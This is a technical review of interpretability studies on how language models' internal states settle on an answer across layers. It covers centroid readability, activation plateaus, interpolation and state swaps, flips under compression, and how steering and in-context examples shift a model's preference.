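The step into the onset layer accounts for 61% to 84% of the curve's rise between the layer before onset and the peak. The curve would climb gradually if answers became readable at different layers for different questions, so a large share of questions must change their nearest centroid at the same layer.

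The states already contain some information before that. Readability at earlier layers is between 20% and 55%, compared with 6% to 8% when Rana shuffles the answers among questions, and 11% to 18% when a vector built only from the question's spelling replaces the state. This early signal doesn't grow as the onset approaches. (A reading of 55% is also above the halfway mark, so the onset rule might pick a different layer on a different sample of questions.)

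Sports are an exception, with readability jumping by only 7 to 19 percentage points, compared with 41 to 52 for countries, cities and languages. Sports are the only answers that aren't names, but they are also the smallest set and all come from one type of question, so it's unclear which of these differences explains the smaller jump.

Rana also checked what the centroids represent, using states from 90% of the way through the layers. Centroids built from one type of question, such as citizenship, identified the same answers in other types 76% to 91% of the time. Centroids built from plain questions worked on reworded ones 85% to 94% of the time. Removing the output directions of all 62 answer names barely changed how readable the answers were, so a centroid isn't just the output vector of its word. It could still be a plan to say that word, if the model represents the plan in other directions.

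### Tightness, and how complete the jump is

Readability applies a threshold, as any nearest-centroid measure does, and it also depends on the whitening. Rana therefore adds a continuous measure on the original states, *tightness*:

*T* = *D*_between / *D*_within

*D*_between is the average squared distance of the centroids from their common centre, and *D*_within is the average squared distance of the questions from their own answer's centroid. Tightness rises when the groups move apart or contract. Because it is a ratio, it doesn't change if all states grow longer by the same factor.

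Tightness can keep rising substantially after readability has nearly reached 100%, as an invented example shows. Suppose two answers have centroids at −*d* and +*d* on a line, and the states for each answer are normally distributed around its centroid with standard deviation *s*. Tightness is then (*d*/*s*)². Readability, the share of states nearest their own centroid, is 84% at a tightness of 1, 98% at 4, and almost 100% at 16.

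In the four models, tightness rises 16- to 25-fold from its lowest to its highest value. The steps into and out of the onset layer together account for 16% to 32% of that rise on a log scale. If the rise were spread evenly across layers, two steps would account for 5% to 13%, depending on the number of layers. Tightness therefore rises faster than average around the onset, but these two steps multiply it by only about 1.6 to 2.8, and at least two thirds of the rise happens elsewhere. Rana reports that tightness keeps rising more slowly for about ten layers after the onset, although Llama-3.2-1B has only six layers after its onset.

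Rana contrasts the jump at the onset with "trained classifiers", which show none. The phrase could suggest probes trained on language models' states, but the comparison is with networks trained to classify images. He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, measured the *separation fuzziness* of the classes in such networks, which is roughly the inverse of tightness, and found that it follows

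*D*_ℓ ≈ ρ^ℓ *D*₀

for some constant ρ below 1. In a network with 20 layers, ρ was 0.818, so the fuzziness halved about every three and a half layers. On a log scale every layer makes equal progress, which is the purest drift one could ask for. The pattern appeared only late in training, and He and Su measured it on the training images. It shows that a deep network can separate classes at an even pace, but it isn't evidence against a jump in language models. An image classifier of this kind also has the whole image available at its first layer, whereas the last position of a prompt has to collect its information from other positions.

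The states at the onset also contain information about answers other than the winning one. Rana calls a wrong answer a *near miss* if the model picks the right option when it sees the same question as multiple choice. For near misses, the right answer's centroid was typically the nearest or second nearest to the state at the onset layer. For other wrong answers, it typically ranked between fourth and eighth. This ranking was about as good as the model's final output probabilities at distinguishing near misses from real gaps in knowledge. If a state had jumped cleanly to one vertex, we would not expect it to lie close to the runner-up.

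### Moving states between centroids

To test whether the models use these positions, Rana took questions that a model had answered wrongly and shifted the state at one layer:

*h*′ = *h* + (*c*_right − *c*_given)

Here *c*_given is the centroid of the wrong answer and *c*_right is the centroid of the correct one. The model then continued as usual and wrote its reply. Rana repeated this at seven depths, from 20% to 90% of the network, on 121 to 233 questions per model.

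At every tested depth before the onset, the shift corrected 0% to 1% of the wrong answers. At 90% of each model's depth, it corrected 97% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, 94% in Qwen2.5-7B and 83% in Llama-3.2-1B. Random shifts of the same length changed 14% to 34% of the replies but produced the right answer in 2% to 4% of cases. Rana also shifted the representations of correctly answered questions toward a wrong answer's centroid, and 68% to 89% of the replies switched to that answer.

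Centroids move apart with depth, so early shifts are much smaller than late ones. They amount to 3% to 5% of the state's length at 20% of depth and 42% to 49% at 90%. Rana ran two checks to see whether this explains the early failures:

- At the last tested depth before the onset, a full shift was 5% to 8% of the state's length and corrected 0% to 1% of the wrong answers. At the first tested depth at or after the onset, a half shift of similar size corrected 4% to 16%.
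- In Llama-3.2-1B, a shift of 17% of the state's length corrected 36% of the wrong answers at the onset layer, but at most 2% at three earlier layers. Enlarging the early shifts to 44% raised this to at most 4%, no better than a random shift of that size.

So the size of the shift doesn't explain the difference. Rana acknowledges that the late successes are weaker evidence than they look, because a large shift close to the output could produce the answer directly, whatever the model was doing before. The contrast around the onset is more convincing, but the change isn't complete there, since the success rate keeps rising with depth afterward. The model's response to the centroids strengthens over many layers, much as tightness does.

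### Whether the answer arrives from earlier positions

To explain why a shift fails at one depth but works a little later, Rana suggests that the answer may reach the last position only at the onset and overwrite anything added before. Rana hasn't tested this. The idea rests on *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), which studied two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, as they completed sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by".

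Only attention carries information between positions, so Geva and colleagues blocked it between chosen positions over several neighbouring layers and measured how much the probability of the model's answer fell. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention from the last position to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, and the critical layers were earlier. The last position therefore seems to receive information about the relation ("is owned by") first and about the subject second.

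The early layers add many facts about the subject to the internal state at its last token. When Geva and colleagues decoded that state into words, close to half of its top 50 tokens were attributes of the subject. Attention in the upper layers then extracts the attribute that completes the sentence. For 68.2% of the queries in GPT-2, the update from attention in at least one layer had the model's final answer as its top token. This happened in about two layers per query on average.

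If the models that Rana studied work the same way, the jump in readability occurs when the answer reaches the last position from an earlier one. The answer might have formed gradually at the subject's position, over layers in which the last position showed little of it. That fits the earlier finding by Wong and colleagues that, in multiple choice, probes can identify the chosen option at an earlier position well before its letter becomes readable at the end. It would also help explain why the jump begins at the same layer for so many different questions, since the same attention heads could move the answer each time.

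"Overwrites" can't be quite literal, however, because each layer adds to the state, and an early shift stays in the sum unless later updates cancel it. The arriving information could be much larger than the shift, though in Llama-3.2-1B even an early shift of 44% of the state's length had no directed effect. Or later layers may respond to a different direction from the one that separates two answers at layer 6, in which case an early shift would survive without affecting the answer.

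Three experiments could distinguish these explanations. Researchers could block attention to the subject around the onset layer and see whether the jump moves to a later layer or disappears. They could compute centroids at the subject's last token and look for an earlier, slower rise in readability there. They could also apply the shift that works at a late layer to an early one. Averages over all positions can't distinguish the explanations, because they hide any movement from one position to another. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, found that related prompts converge in the middle-to-late layers of three small models, but they averaged the states of all tokens for most prompts.

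### Right and wrong answers rotate apart

Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, describes a more gradual process. The study uses 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport, each with one correct and one incorrect answer that fit in a single token. One of them asks whether a 68-year-old retiree should buy high-yield or treasury bonds. Marín ran every question three times: with the correct token appended, with the incorrect token appended, and with nothing appended. At each layer, the *displacement* of a run is the difference between its state and the state without an answer:

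*d*⁺ = *h*⁺ − *h*^q and *d*⁻ = *h*⁻ − *h*^q

In six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, the two displacements had nearly equal lengths at every depth, differing by at most 5.5% on average. But their directions diverged. The cosine of the angle between them fell from 1.00 before the first layer to between 0.65 and 0.80 at intermediate depth, or angles of about 37° to 49°. A seventh model gave flat results, probably because its tokenizer split some answers into several tokens.

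Marín also used the logit lens to compute κ, the correct token's share of the combined probability of the two candidates. κ is the sigmoid of the margin between them. In the runs with the correct token, κ ended between 0.72 and 0.93. In the runs with the incorrect token, its minimum was between 0.08 and 0.32, reached 85% to 100% of the way through the layers. At a κ of 0.08, the incorrect token is about 11.5 times as probable as the correct one, a margin of −2.4 nats.

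The paper's title describes this as rejecting a wrong answer, but the model gives the wrong token more probability after reading it, which looks at least as much like accepting it. Marín acknowledges both interpretations. Appending an unrelated token of similar frequency would help distinguish them, and Marín names this as the next experiment.

The cosine of 1.00 before the first layer also raises doubts about the method. Two different tokens have different vectors from the start, so the displacements should already differ at that point. A cosine of 1.00 would make sense if the states came from a position that held the same token in both runs.

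Marín also replaced the state at one layer of the incorrect run with the state from the correct run. This recovered almost none of the correct token's logit at any layer in LLaMA-2 13B, and produced no consistent recovery in Mistral 7B. Marín takes this as a sign that no single layer is responsible. But if the two runs differ only in their last token, replacing the state at that position turns one run into the other from that layer on, so recovery should be complete at every layer. A third model, StableLM-2, did show full recovery at every layer, but Marín excluded it as an error. Its recovery exceeded 100% on some questions, so something was probably wrong there too. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether the process happens in one layer or many.

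### Do the two accounts conflict?

Rana describes a sudden change and Marín a gradual one, but they measure different events. In Rana's questions, the model has to produce an answer that isn't in the prompt, and the measure assigns a state to one of up to 24 groups. In Marín's, the answer is in the input, and the measure compares the model's reactions to two given tokens. A model could therefore react over many layers to a word in its input and still retrieve a word that isn't there in a single layer.

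Both studies include a version of Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters, which makes a rough comparison of the timing possible. Marín trained a probe to distinguish the correct runs from the incorrect ones, and in this model its accuracy peaked at 41% of depth. Rana's onset comes at 62%, and Marín's κ reaches its minimum at 87%. Given how much the readout alone can shift the apparent layer, the three figures don't contradict each other. (The peak in intrinsic dimension that Joshi and colleagues found around the middle of most models is a fourth such landmark.)

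It is harder to compare how abrupt the change is. Marín's cosine is an average over 300 questions, so it would fall gradually even if the two displacements separated abruptly at a different layer for each question. Rana's readability has the opposite weakness, because its threshold can make a small movement look like a jump. A direct comparison would follow single questions through the same model and measure both the angle between two answers and the distance to each centroid. Until someone does this, tightness is probably the best guide to how gradual the change is in Rana's models. It rises over a long stretch of layers, with a steep part.

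Layers are discrete steps. Llama-3.1-8B computes no state between layers 14 and 15 except the one after attention, so a jump there only means that this step does much more than its neighbours. Readability rises by 48 points in a single layer of Gemma-2-9B and by 39 in a single layer of Llama-3.2-1B, although one layer is only 2.4% of Gemma's depth and 6.3% of Llama's. If readability followed the same smooth curve over depth in both models, the rise per layer should be smaller in Gemma. Two models from different companies are weak evidence, but the comparison suggests that the jump comes from particular components in one layer and not from coarse sampling of a smooth process.

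A layer first adds the output of attention to the state, then the output of a sub-network that works on each position separately. Examining the state between these two additions can test whether the answer arrives from the subject's position. If it does, most of the jump should already be present.

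## What happens to the answer when a state is moved little by little

A researcher can take two states at the same layer that lead to different outputs, move one toward the other in steps as small as desired, and see what the remaining layers produce from each intermediate state. This allows finer steps than comparing successive layers, because the step from one layer to the next can't be divided. Rana's shifts between answer centroids were a coarse version of this method, with only a few step sizes.

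### Interpolating between two prompts

Let *A* and *B* be the states for two prompts at the same layer and position. *Interpolation* replaces *A* with

*h*(α) = *A* + α(*B* − *A*)

where α runs from 0 to 1. If *F* stands for the remaining layers, the change in the output is

*d*(α) = ‖*F*(*h*(α)) − *F*(*A*)‖

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) applied this to Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For each of 50 evenly spaced values of α, they replaced the state at the last position after the first layer and measured how far the state after the last layer moved.

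In one pair of prompts, "The house at the end of the street was" continued with either "very" or "in". The model's top prediction was "quiet" after the first and "a" after the second. For three dissimilar pairs like this one, the curve in Qwen2-0.5B was flat at first, rose sharply, and then flattened again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat stretches *stable regions*. For three similar pairs, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was nearly straight.

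The softmax can't explain why the dissimilar curves are steep, because *d* is measured before it. The difference between the logits of the top two predictions also changed in a similar way. The straight lines may not mean that both prompts lie in the same stable region, as Janiak and colleagues suggest, because any smooth function looks nearly straight over a short enough distance. The researchers also divide each curve by its final value, which hides how little the output may have changed in total.

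A test on more prompts used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. The steepest part of the curve was steeper in larger models and grew steeper with training, while models with random weights gave nearly straight lines. In two-dimensional slices through three states, the outputs blended smoothly at first. As training continued, they formed distinct patches whose borders sharpened, and some patches seemed to split.

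These pairs are less clean than the hand-written ones. When two prompts differ only in their last token, setting α to 1 reproduces the second prompt's run exactly. When the prompts are unrelated, the later layers still attend to the first prompt's earlier tokens, so even the run at α = 1 is a mix of the two prompts that no real text produced.

The 50 values of α are about 0.02 apart, so the experiment can't resolve anything finer. Because these models are continuous, the sharp rise must be a steep change rather than a jump.

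### How many small changes add up to a steep one

Interpolating after layer 7 of Qwen2-1.5B instead of layer 1 gave smoother curves, though they still rose sharply near the middle. *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) explains why by repeating the experiment in GPT-2 Large and recording the states at every later layer. The flat stretches, which the paper calls *activation plateaus*, formed gradually, as each layer flattened them a little more and sharpened the boundary between them. The sharpness depended mostly on the number of layers between the interpolation and the measurement, although early layers sharpened the curve more than late ones.

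Suppose, for illustration, that each layer multiplies a state's distance from the boundary by 1.2. The distance grows about 6-fold after 10 layers and 38-fold after 20, so two states that start close together on opposite sides of the boundary end up far apart. The output seems to jump when plotted against α, even though the two states separate gradually with depth, by the same factor at every layer.

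Depth may also explain part of the effect of model size, since OLMo-7B has 32 layers and OLMo-1B has 16. But Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B both have 28 layers, so depth can't explain any difference between those two. It also can't explain the effect of training, which doesn't change the number of layers.

Shinkle and Heimersheim then looked for the component that causes the plateaus. At every layer, they fixed the output of either attention or the sub-network that follows it to its average over all interpolation steps. Fixing attention changed the curves little, while fixing the sub-networks removed the plateaus completely. A version of the model without the usual rescaling of states still had plateaus. So the sub-networks cause the sharpening in this experiment, which tests how the network handles a difference already present at the last position. Attention is the likely source of the jump in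 readability that Rana found, which concerns how the answer reaches that position.

The network's internal state changes much more than its output does. Janiak and colleagues studied the gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B, which are units that open or close depending on their input. They counted how many gates switched on the way from one prompt to a dissimilar one. Hundreds or thousands did, although the output seemed to cross only one boundary.

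### What later work supports and disputes

Janiak and colleagues report similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, "with a notable exception of Gemma". They don't say which Gemma model they tried or what its curves looked like. A 2024 workshop version, *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper with more compute*, describes the experiments as preliminary.

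Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, later found plateaus in six models, including Gemma-2-9B, using a different test. They rotated real states at an early layer toward a chosen direction, keeping their length constant, and measured the response near the end of the network. Small rotations had little effect, and larger ones had much more. This makes it less likely that Gemma lacks plateaus altogether, but the original exception still seems to be unexplained, because this test rotated one state instead of interpolating between two.

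The same study asks whether some directions leave the plateau sooner than others. Its main candidates are differences between average states, the same construction as the difference of class means, for contrasts such as male and female or English and another language. It models the response to a push with components *x*₁ and *x*₂ along two such directions as a function of

*w*₁|*x*₁|^*p* + *w*₂|*x*₂|^*p*

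where the weights *w* reflect how sensitive the model is to each direction. If *p* is 2, a push along a mixture of the two works as well as a push along either one, once their sensitivities are equalised. If *p* is larger, the mixture needs a stronger push. The median for these contrasts was 2.30, while random directions and differences between randomly paired states came out close to 2. For an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the required push grows by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/*p*). At 2.30 this is only about 5%, compared with 41% if each direction had a completely independent threshold. The effect appeared in all six models, but it is small.

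Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think plateaus may correct errors. When a network stores more features than it has dimensions, the features interfere with each other, and ignoring small deviations would suppress that interference. They acknowledge other explanations, including general robustness learned in training and a tendency to return unusual states to the region where real ones lie.

What counts as a *stable region* also depends on how it is defined. *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa, 2026) defines these regions by a chosen measure of the output and treats them as specific to the layers that follow. A looser tolerance for change in that measure merges regions, and a stricter one divides them.

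Some paths between two answers have more than two plateaus. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) multiplied each token's weight in attention by a "duration", which is normally 1. They gave Llama-3-8B a sentence containing "apple" four times and asked how many fruits it mentioned. As they reduced the total duration of the four words from 4 to 1, the model's answer moved through 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the probabilities changed continuously between them. On 200 counting tasks, they found 190% more distinct answers than a model that only counted tokens would give. These inputs are also artificial, since no text contains half a token, but the model responded to them as meaningful quantities and didn't jump straight from one end to the other.

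### A steep boundary can still have states near it

Interpolation supports the claim that the output changes steeply when a state crosses a boundary. It doesn't support the separate claim that the states real text produces stay away from the boundary. The researcher creates the states at α = 0.3 or 0.5 by averaging two vectors, and real prompts might produce many states like them or none.

An earlier experiment by Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, comes closest to testing the second claim. They rotated states from real text in random directions and found that the output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. When they started from artificial states with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the output began to change immediately. Real states therefore seem to lie where the output is unusually stable.

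Heimersheim warns that this may only show that GPT-2 behaves strangely on unfamiliar states. It also doesn't measure the distance to the nearest boundary. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, an evenly random direction typically has only 1/√768 of its length, or 3.6%, along any one given direction. A state could be close to a boundary on one side and still withstand most random pushes. (The experiment matched its directions to the spread of real states, which changes this figure but doesn't remove the problem.)

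In the same report, pushing a state toward another real state changed the output sooner than pushing it in a random direction, but Heimersheim later wrote that a better baseline might explain much of the difference.

Measurements of the output are evidence against a gap at the boundary between answers. In the study of compressed models described earlier, Felicio measured the margin between the top two tokens for 42 combinations of a model and a set of texts. In all 42, the density of margins was highest near a tie and fell as the margin grew. Most tokens still have large margins, but no dip around zero separates one preferred token from the other. These tokens come from running text, so the margins between the letters of a multiple-choice question could be distributed differently.

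This is compatible with stable regions, because the output probabilities can stay nearly constant while two tokens are almost tied. After "The house at the end of the street was very", for example, a model might give "quiet" and "dark" almost the same probability throughout a whole plateau. A tiny disturbance would then change the top token without taking the state out of the region. The border of a stable region is therefore not the same as the surface where two answers tie. A plateau could correspond to the middle of an edge of the probability simplex, where two tokens split the probability evenly, rather than to a corner, where one token has all of it.

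### Why near-ties determine the number of flips

Felicio's compressed models show how flips arise without large movements. Compression stores a model's numbers less precisely or removes some of them, which disturbs every logit a little. Let *g* be the original margin of the top token over the runner-up and Δ*g* the change in it. The runner-up overtakes when

Δ*g* < −*g*

For small disturbances, Felicio derives the share of tokens that flip:

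flip rate ≈ ½ · ρ(0) · E|Δ*g*|

Here E|Δ*g*| is the average size of the change, measured where the original margin is below 1 nat, and ρ(0) is the density of margins at zero, which is the share of tokens per nat of margin that are very close to a tie.

For Gemma-3-4B, one estimate of ρ(0) is 0.097. Suppose a disturbance moves every margin by 0.2 nats, up or down with equal chance. About 0.097 × 0.2, or 1.9%, of the tokens have a margin below 0.2. Half of these, or about 1% of all tokens, move toward the tie and flip. The other 99% keep their top token, although their margins move just as far. If there were twice as many near-ties, the same disturbance would cause twice as many flips. In this example, whether a token flips depends only on its starting margin and the direction of the movement.

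The factor of one half assumes that disturbances are as likely to narrow a margin as to widen it. Felicio found that a median of 50.4% of the changes narrowed it. The formula has no fitted constant, and the typical ratio of observed to predicted flips was between 0.93 and 1.09 for each of the five sets of texts. It counts only flips in which the second-ranked token overtakes the first, which were a median of 87% of flips in the range tested. In the rest, a third token takes the lead.

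The same calculation explains why a disturbance causes more flips on some texts than on others. In solutions to grade-school math problems, the models give one token nearly all the probability at most positions, so few positions are close to a tie. Near-ties are more common in ordinary prose, where more positions have plausible alternatives.

Felicio also compares the flip rate with the *total variation*, the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others. Across all 802 disturbed copies, the median ratio of the flip rate to the average total variation was 1.05, so when an average of 2% of the probability moves, about 2% of the top tokens change. The earlier bound, that a flip requires at least half the original gap in probability to move, held for all 2.76 million flipped tokens that Felicio checked.

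In a *mixture of experts*, a model that routes each token to a few of many sub-networks, the state can jump, but this often leaves the answer unchanged. Felicio compressed two such models to 4 bits per weight. The selected set of experts changed in 40% to 57% of layer-token combinations, but these routing changes accounted for only 7% to 15% of the flips. At 8 bits, which disturbs the model less, they accounted for 48% to 66%, though some of that may come from rounding in the routing scores.

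The formula applies only while disturbances are small. With 2 bits per weight, 94% to 100% of the top tokens changed, and a large margin no longer protected them. Felicio also measured outputs rather than inner states, so the study shows only that flips don't need a large movement *along the margin*. Cooper and colleagues studied another example, the rounding differences between graphics processors.

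### Swapping states between two phrasings

A different intervention replaces one real state with another without passing through the states in between. *StateSwap* uses two phrasings of the same multiple-choice question. The *support* phrasing asks the model to reason step by step and pick the correct options, and the *elimination* phrasing asks it to pick the wrong ones. Both should identify the same answer, but the model is often inconsistent.

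Each prompt ends with an added token that was not in the model's training data. The experiment runs both phrasings, saves the states at this token, and copies the full state from one run into the other at each layer from 11 to 20 in Qwen-2.5-7B and from 21 to 40 in GLM-4-9B. These layers were chosen because the states for the two phrasings differ most clearly there. The model then writes its reasoning and answer as usual. In the table, overlap is the number of questions answered correctly under both phrasings, divided by the number answered correctly under at least one.

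| Model and test | Support: before → after | Elimination: before → after | Overlap: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 17 MMLU subjects | 65.5% → 66.5% | 65.4% → 66.3% | 75.5% → 76.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Chinese medical questions | 77.1% → 80.3% | 74.4% → 77.5% | 78.1% → 81.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, 17 MMLU subjects | 66.5% → 69.2% | 68.7% → 72.4% | 73.0% → 78.2% |
| GLM-4-9B, Chinese medical questions | 75.9% → 76.8% | 73.5% → 77.9% | 78.7% → 82.5% |

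Increases and decreases partly cancel out in these averages. On the medical questions, the swap led GLM-4-9B to rule out more wrong options in 15.2% of cases and fewer in 11.4%. For Qwen-2.5-7B on the MMLU subjects, the figures were 7.3% and 7.2%.

The swapped state clearly affects the answer, but it doesn't seem to transfer the other run's answer. If it did, the two phrasings would exchange accuracies, and the one that started ahead would become less accurate. Instead, it became more accurate in all four rows. A higher score could partly reflect better agreement between wordings, because each phrasing was run with two wordings and a question counts as correct only if both runs are right.

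Controls show that the content of the state matters. The median similarity to the original response (where 1 means no change) was 0.88 after a swap between phrasings, 0.66 after the state was set to zero, and 0.62 after it was replaced with a random state from the same layer. But the method works only in a narrow setting. When the added token came before the answer options instead of after them, more than 95% of the responses were incoherent or unusable.

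Swaps like these give very little evidence about intermediate states, because α goes from 0 to 1 in a single step. An answer that changes after a swap could have changed at any point in between, steeply or gradually. The written reasoning adds another uncertainty, because the swap may change only the first few words, and the answer may then change hundreds of tokens later as the text diverges. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) avoids this second problem by measuring the next token's log-probability after a similar swap between two prompts with the same meaning, but it also replaces the whole state at once.

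Researchers could learn more by taking questions that a model answers differently under the two phrasings, blending the two states in small steps, and recording the margin between the two answers at each step, before the model writes anything. This would show how abruptly the model's preference shifts from one answer to the other. To find out whether the model ever reaches intermediate states without intervention, they would also have to check whether any states from real prompts, such as ones whose wording falls between support and elimination, lie close to the blends.

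## How preference shifts as evidence builds up in the context

In ordinary use, new text in the context, such as another example or user message, changes a model's answer without anyone blending its internal states. Researchers can record the margin after each addition to see whether it shifts a little each time or mostly at one point.

### A formula for examples and steering

Bigelow and colleagues treat the examples in a prompt as evidence about how the model should answer. Suppose every example shows an answer that fits one persona, *c*, and let *c*′ stand for the alternative, that the persona doesn't apply. After the model has read the context *x*, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of the persona as

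log [*p*(*c*|*x*) / *p*(*c*′|*x*)] = log [*p*(*c*) / *p*(*c*′)] + log [*p*(*x*|*c*) / *p*(*x*|*c*′)]

The first term on the right, the constant *b*, is the preference before any examples. It is negative if the model rarely answers like the persona on its own.

The second term is the evidence. Every example fits *c* and contradicts *c*′, so if all examples counted equally, this term would grow in proportion to their number, *N*. Earlier studies had found that each further example improves a model's predictions by less than the one before, following a power law. Bigelow and colleagues therefore let the *n*th example contribute *A*/*n*^α, and the sum over all *N* examples is approximately

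Σ *A*/*n*^α ≈ [*A*/(1 − α)] · *N*^(1−α) = γ*N*^(1−α)

The constant γ sets how much the examples count overall, and α sets how quickly the value of each additional example declines. If α is 0, all examples count equally. If α is 0.5, doubling the evidence takes four times as many examples.

Steering adds *m* times a vector *d* to the state at one layer. If the log-odds are a linear function of that state, with weights *w*, the addition raises them by *m*(*w* · *d*) whatever the prompt says. Writing *a* for *w* · *d* gives the full model:

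log-odds = *a*·*m* + *b* + γ*N*^(1−α)

Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change in the model's prior belief. The formula can't confirm this interpretation, because it adds *a*·*m* to the total and would look the same if steering worked as extra evidence. It does predict that the effects of steering and examples add up on the log-odds scale, which can be tested.

The preference flips where the log-odds are zero. Solving for *N* gives the *crossover point*, the number of examples at which the persona draws level with the alternative:

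*N*\* = [−(*a*·*m* + *b*) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

### A worked case

Take *a* = 1, *b* = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The log-odds are then *m* − 6 + √*N*.

| Examples | Log-odds, no steering | Probability | Log-odds, *m* = 2 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.0025 | −4 | 0.018 |
| 4 | −4 | 0.018 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 16 | −2 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 0 | 0.50 | +2 | 0.88 |
| 64 | +2 | 0.88 | +4 | 0.98 |
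| 100 | +4 | 0.98 | +6 | 0.9975 |

Without steering, the crossover comes at 36 examples. Steering with a strength of 2 lowers it to 16, and steering with −2 raises it to 64. Equal-sized changes on the log-odds scale therefore move the crossover by different numbers of examples.

In this case, no single example raises the probability by more than about two percentage points, and going from 0.1 to 0.9 takes about 53 examples. On the log-odds scale, the first example adds the most, 1 nat, while the 36th, which brings the probability to 0.5, adds only 0.08. The first example accounts for an eighth of the total change in log-odds over the first 64, yet it leaves the answer unchanged and the probability below 0.01.

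Bigelow and colleagues describe the crossover as a boundary between two phases, where a slight change in steering or context can suddenly change behaviour. In the worked case, changing *m* from −1 to +1 raises the probability from 0.27 to 0.73 with 36 examples but only from 0.001 to 0.007 with none, although the log-odds rise by 2 in both cases. The change looks sudden because a steady shift in log-odds is expressed as a probability, as in the twelve-layer example at the start.

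### Tests on personas and flipped labels

In the main experiments, models answered whether they would say a given statement, such as one that a narcissist or a moral nihilist might agree with. Each of the five personas had 1,000 questions. The answer that matched the persona was "yes" for half of them, so a general tendency to agree couldn't be mistaken for the persona.

For each persona, Bigelow and colleagues tested 25 example counts, from 0 to 128, at each of 29 steering strengths. They averaged the probability of a matching answer over 100 random sequences of examples for each of the 725 combinations, then fitted the four constants to those averages. To test the fit, they left out about three neighbouring steering strengths at a time and predicted the results at those strengths.

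Another test used sentences from financial news, which models normally label as positive, neutral or negative. The examples swapped these labels, and the test compared the formula's predictions with the probability the model gave to the new label. The model needed many more examples to adopt the swapped labels than to adopt a persona.

| Test | Correlation with held-out averages | Correlation of predicted and observed crossovers |
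|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B, five personas | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, personas | 0.98 | not reported |
| Flipped sentiment labels | 0.96 | not reported |
| Traits that models already tend to show | 0.87 | not reported |

The correlations in the middle column are an easier test than they seem. The models often adopted a persona after a few examples, so many of the averages are close to 1, and any curve with the right flat stretches will correlate well with them. The held-out data also differ from the fitted data only in steering strength, and the held-out strengths usually fall between fitted ones, so the correlations don't test whether constants fitted to one persona would work for another. Predicting the crossovers is harder, because it depends on the steep part of the curve.

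Steering followed the predicted S-shaped curve only within a limited range of strengths, which for Llama-3.1-8B was −3 to 3 for three personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. With much stronger steering, the probability of a matching answer moved toward 0.5, the level expected from guessing, even after many examples. In phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that this model may represent the persona non-linearly or not at all, or that their method of constructing the vector failed.

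The formula also assumes a choice between two alternatives. The sentiment test has three labels, but the formula treats it as a choice between the old labelling and the new one. A question with four open options would need up to three separate log-odds, each with its own constants.

The constants describe averages over the 100 sequences, and a gradual average could hide a jump in each sequence. Bigelow and colleagues note that the formula fits averages better than raw data. The probabilities for single sequences near the crossover would show whether such jumps occur.

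One exploratory result hints at an abrupt change inside the model. Researchers normally compute steering vectors from questions without examples. When Bigelow and colleagues recomputed the vector for one persona with examples in the prompt, its direction changed suddenly after the first example and then slowly as more followed. The direction that separates the two answers may therefore change well before the model's preference switches from one answer to the other. If so, a fixed direction could become a less accurate measure of the preference as the context grows.

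### Counting letters one turn at a time

Examples of a persona all support that same persona. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) mixed evidence for both sides, so they could measure how much weight each piece carried. They showed seven models a series of letters, one per turn of a conversation, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. The standard version had 40 letters, 22 of one target and 18 of the other.

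The researchers set the model's reply to "WAIT" on every turn except the last, so that it received the whole series. They then collected two answers from that same history, one given directly and one given after written reasoning.

A running tally solves the task. Let *x*ᵢ be +1 if the *i*th letter is the first target, −1 if it is the second, and 0 for any other letter. The tally starts at zero and follows

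*z*ᵢ = *z*ᵢ₋₁ + *x*ᵢ

Its sign at the end gives the answer, and every target letter counts the same wherever it appears. To see how models actually weight the letters, Xue and colleagues fitted a regression across trials:

*y* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*_T*x*_T + ε

Here the margin *y* is the difference between the final scores of the two target letters. The *integration weight* *w*ᵢ measures how much a letter at position *i* shifts *y*.

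When models answered directly, the weights had a minor peak at the first letter, stayed small for most of the series, and rose strongly toward the end. On average, the models gave the correct letter no more probability than an uninformed guess would, except when one letter led by a wide margin. When they reasoned in writing first, the weights were nearly equal at all positions, and the answers improved at every length and level of difficulty.

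Uneven weights can change the model's answer. Suppose, as an invented example, that E appears 22 times and H 18 times, and the last five letters are all H. With a weight of 0.5 at every position, the margin of E over H is 0.5 × 4 = 2. If the weight is only 0.05 for the first 35 letters but still 0.5 for the last five, the first 35 contribute 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 and the last five contribute −2.5. The margin is then about −2, so the model answers H. With weights like these, the preference would keep switching with each run of recent letters instead of settling as the count grows.

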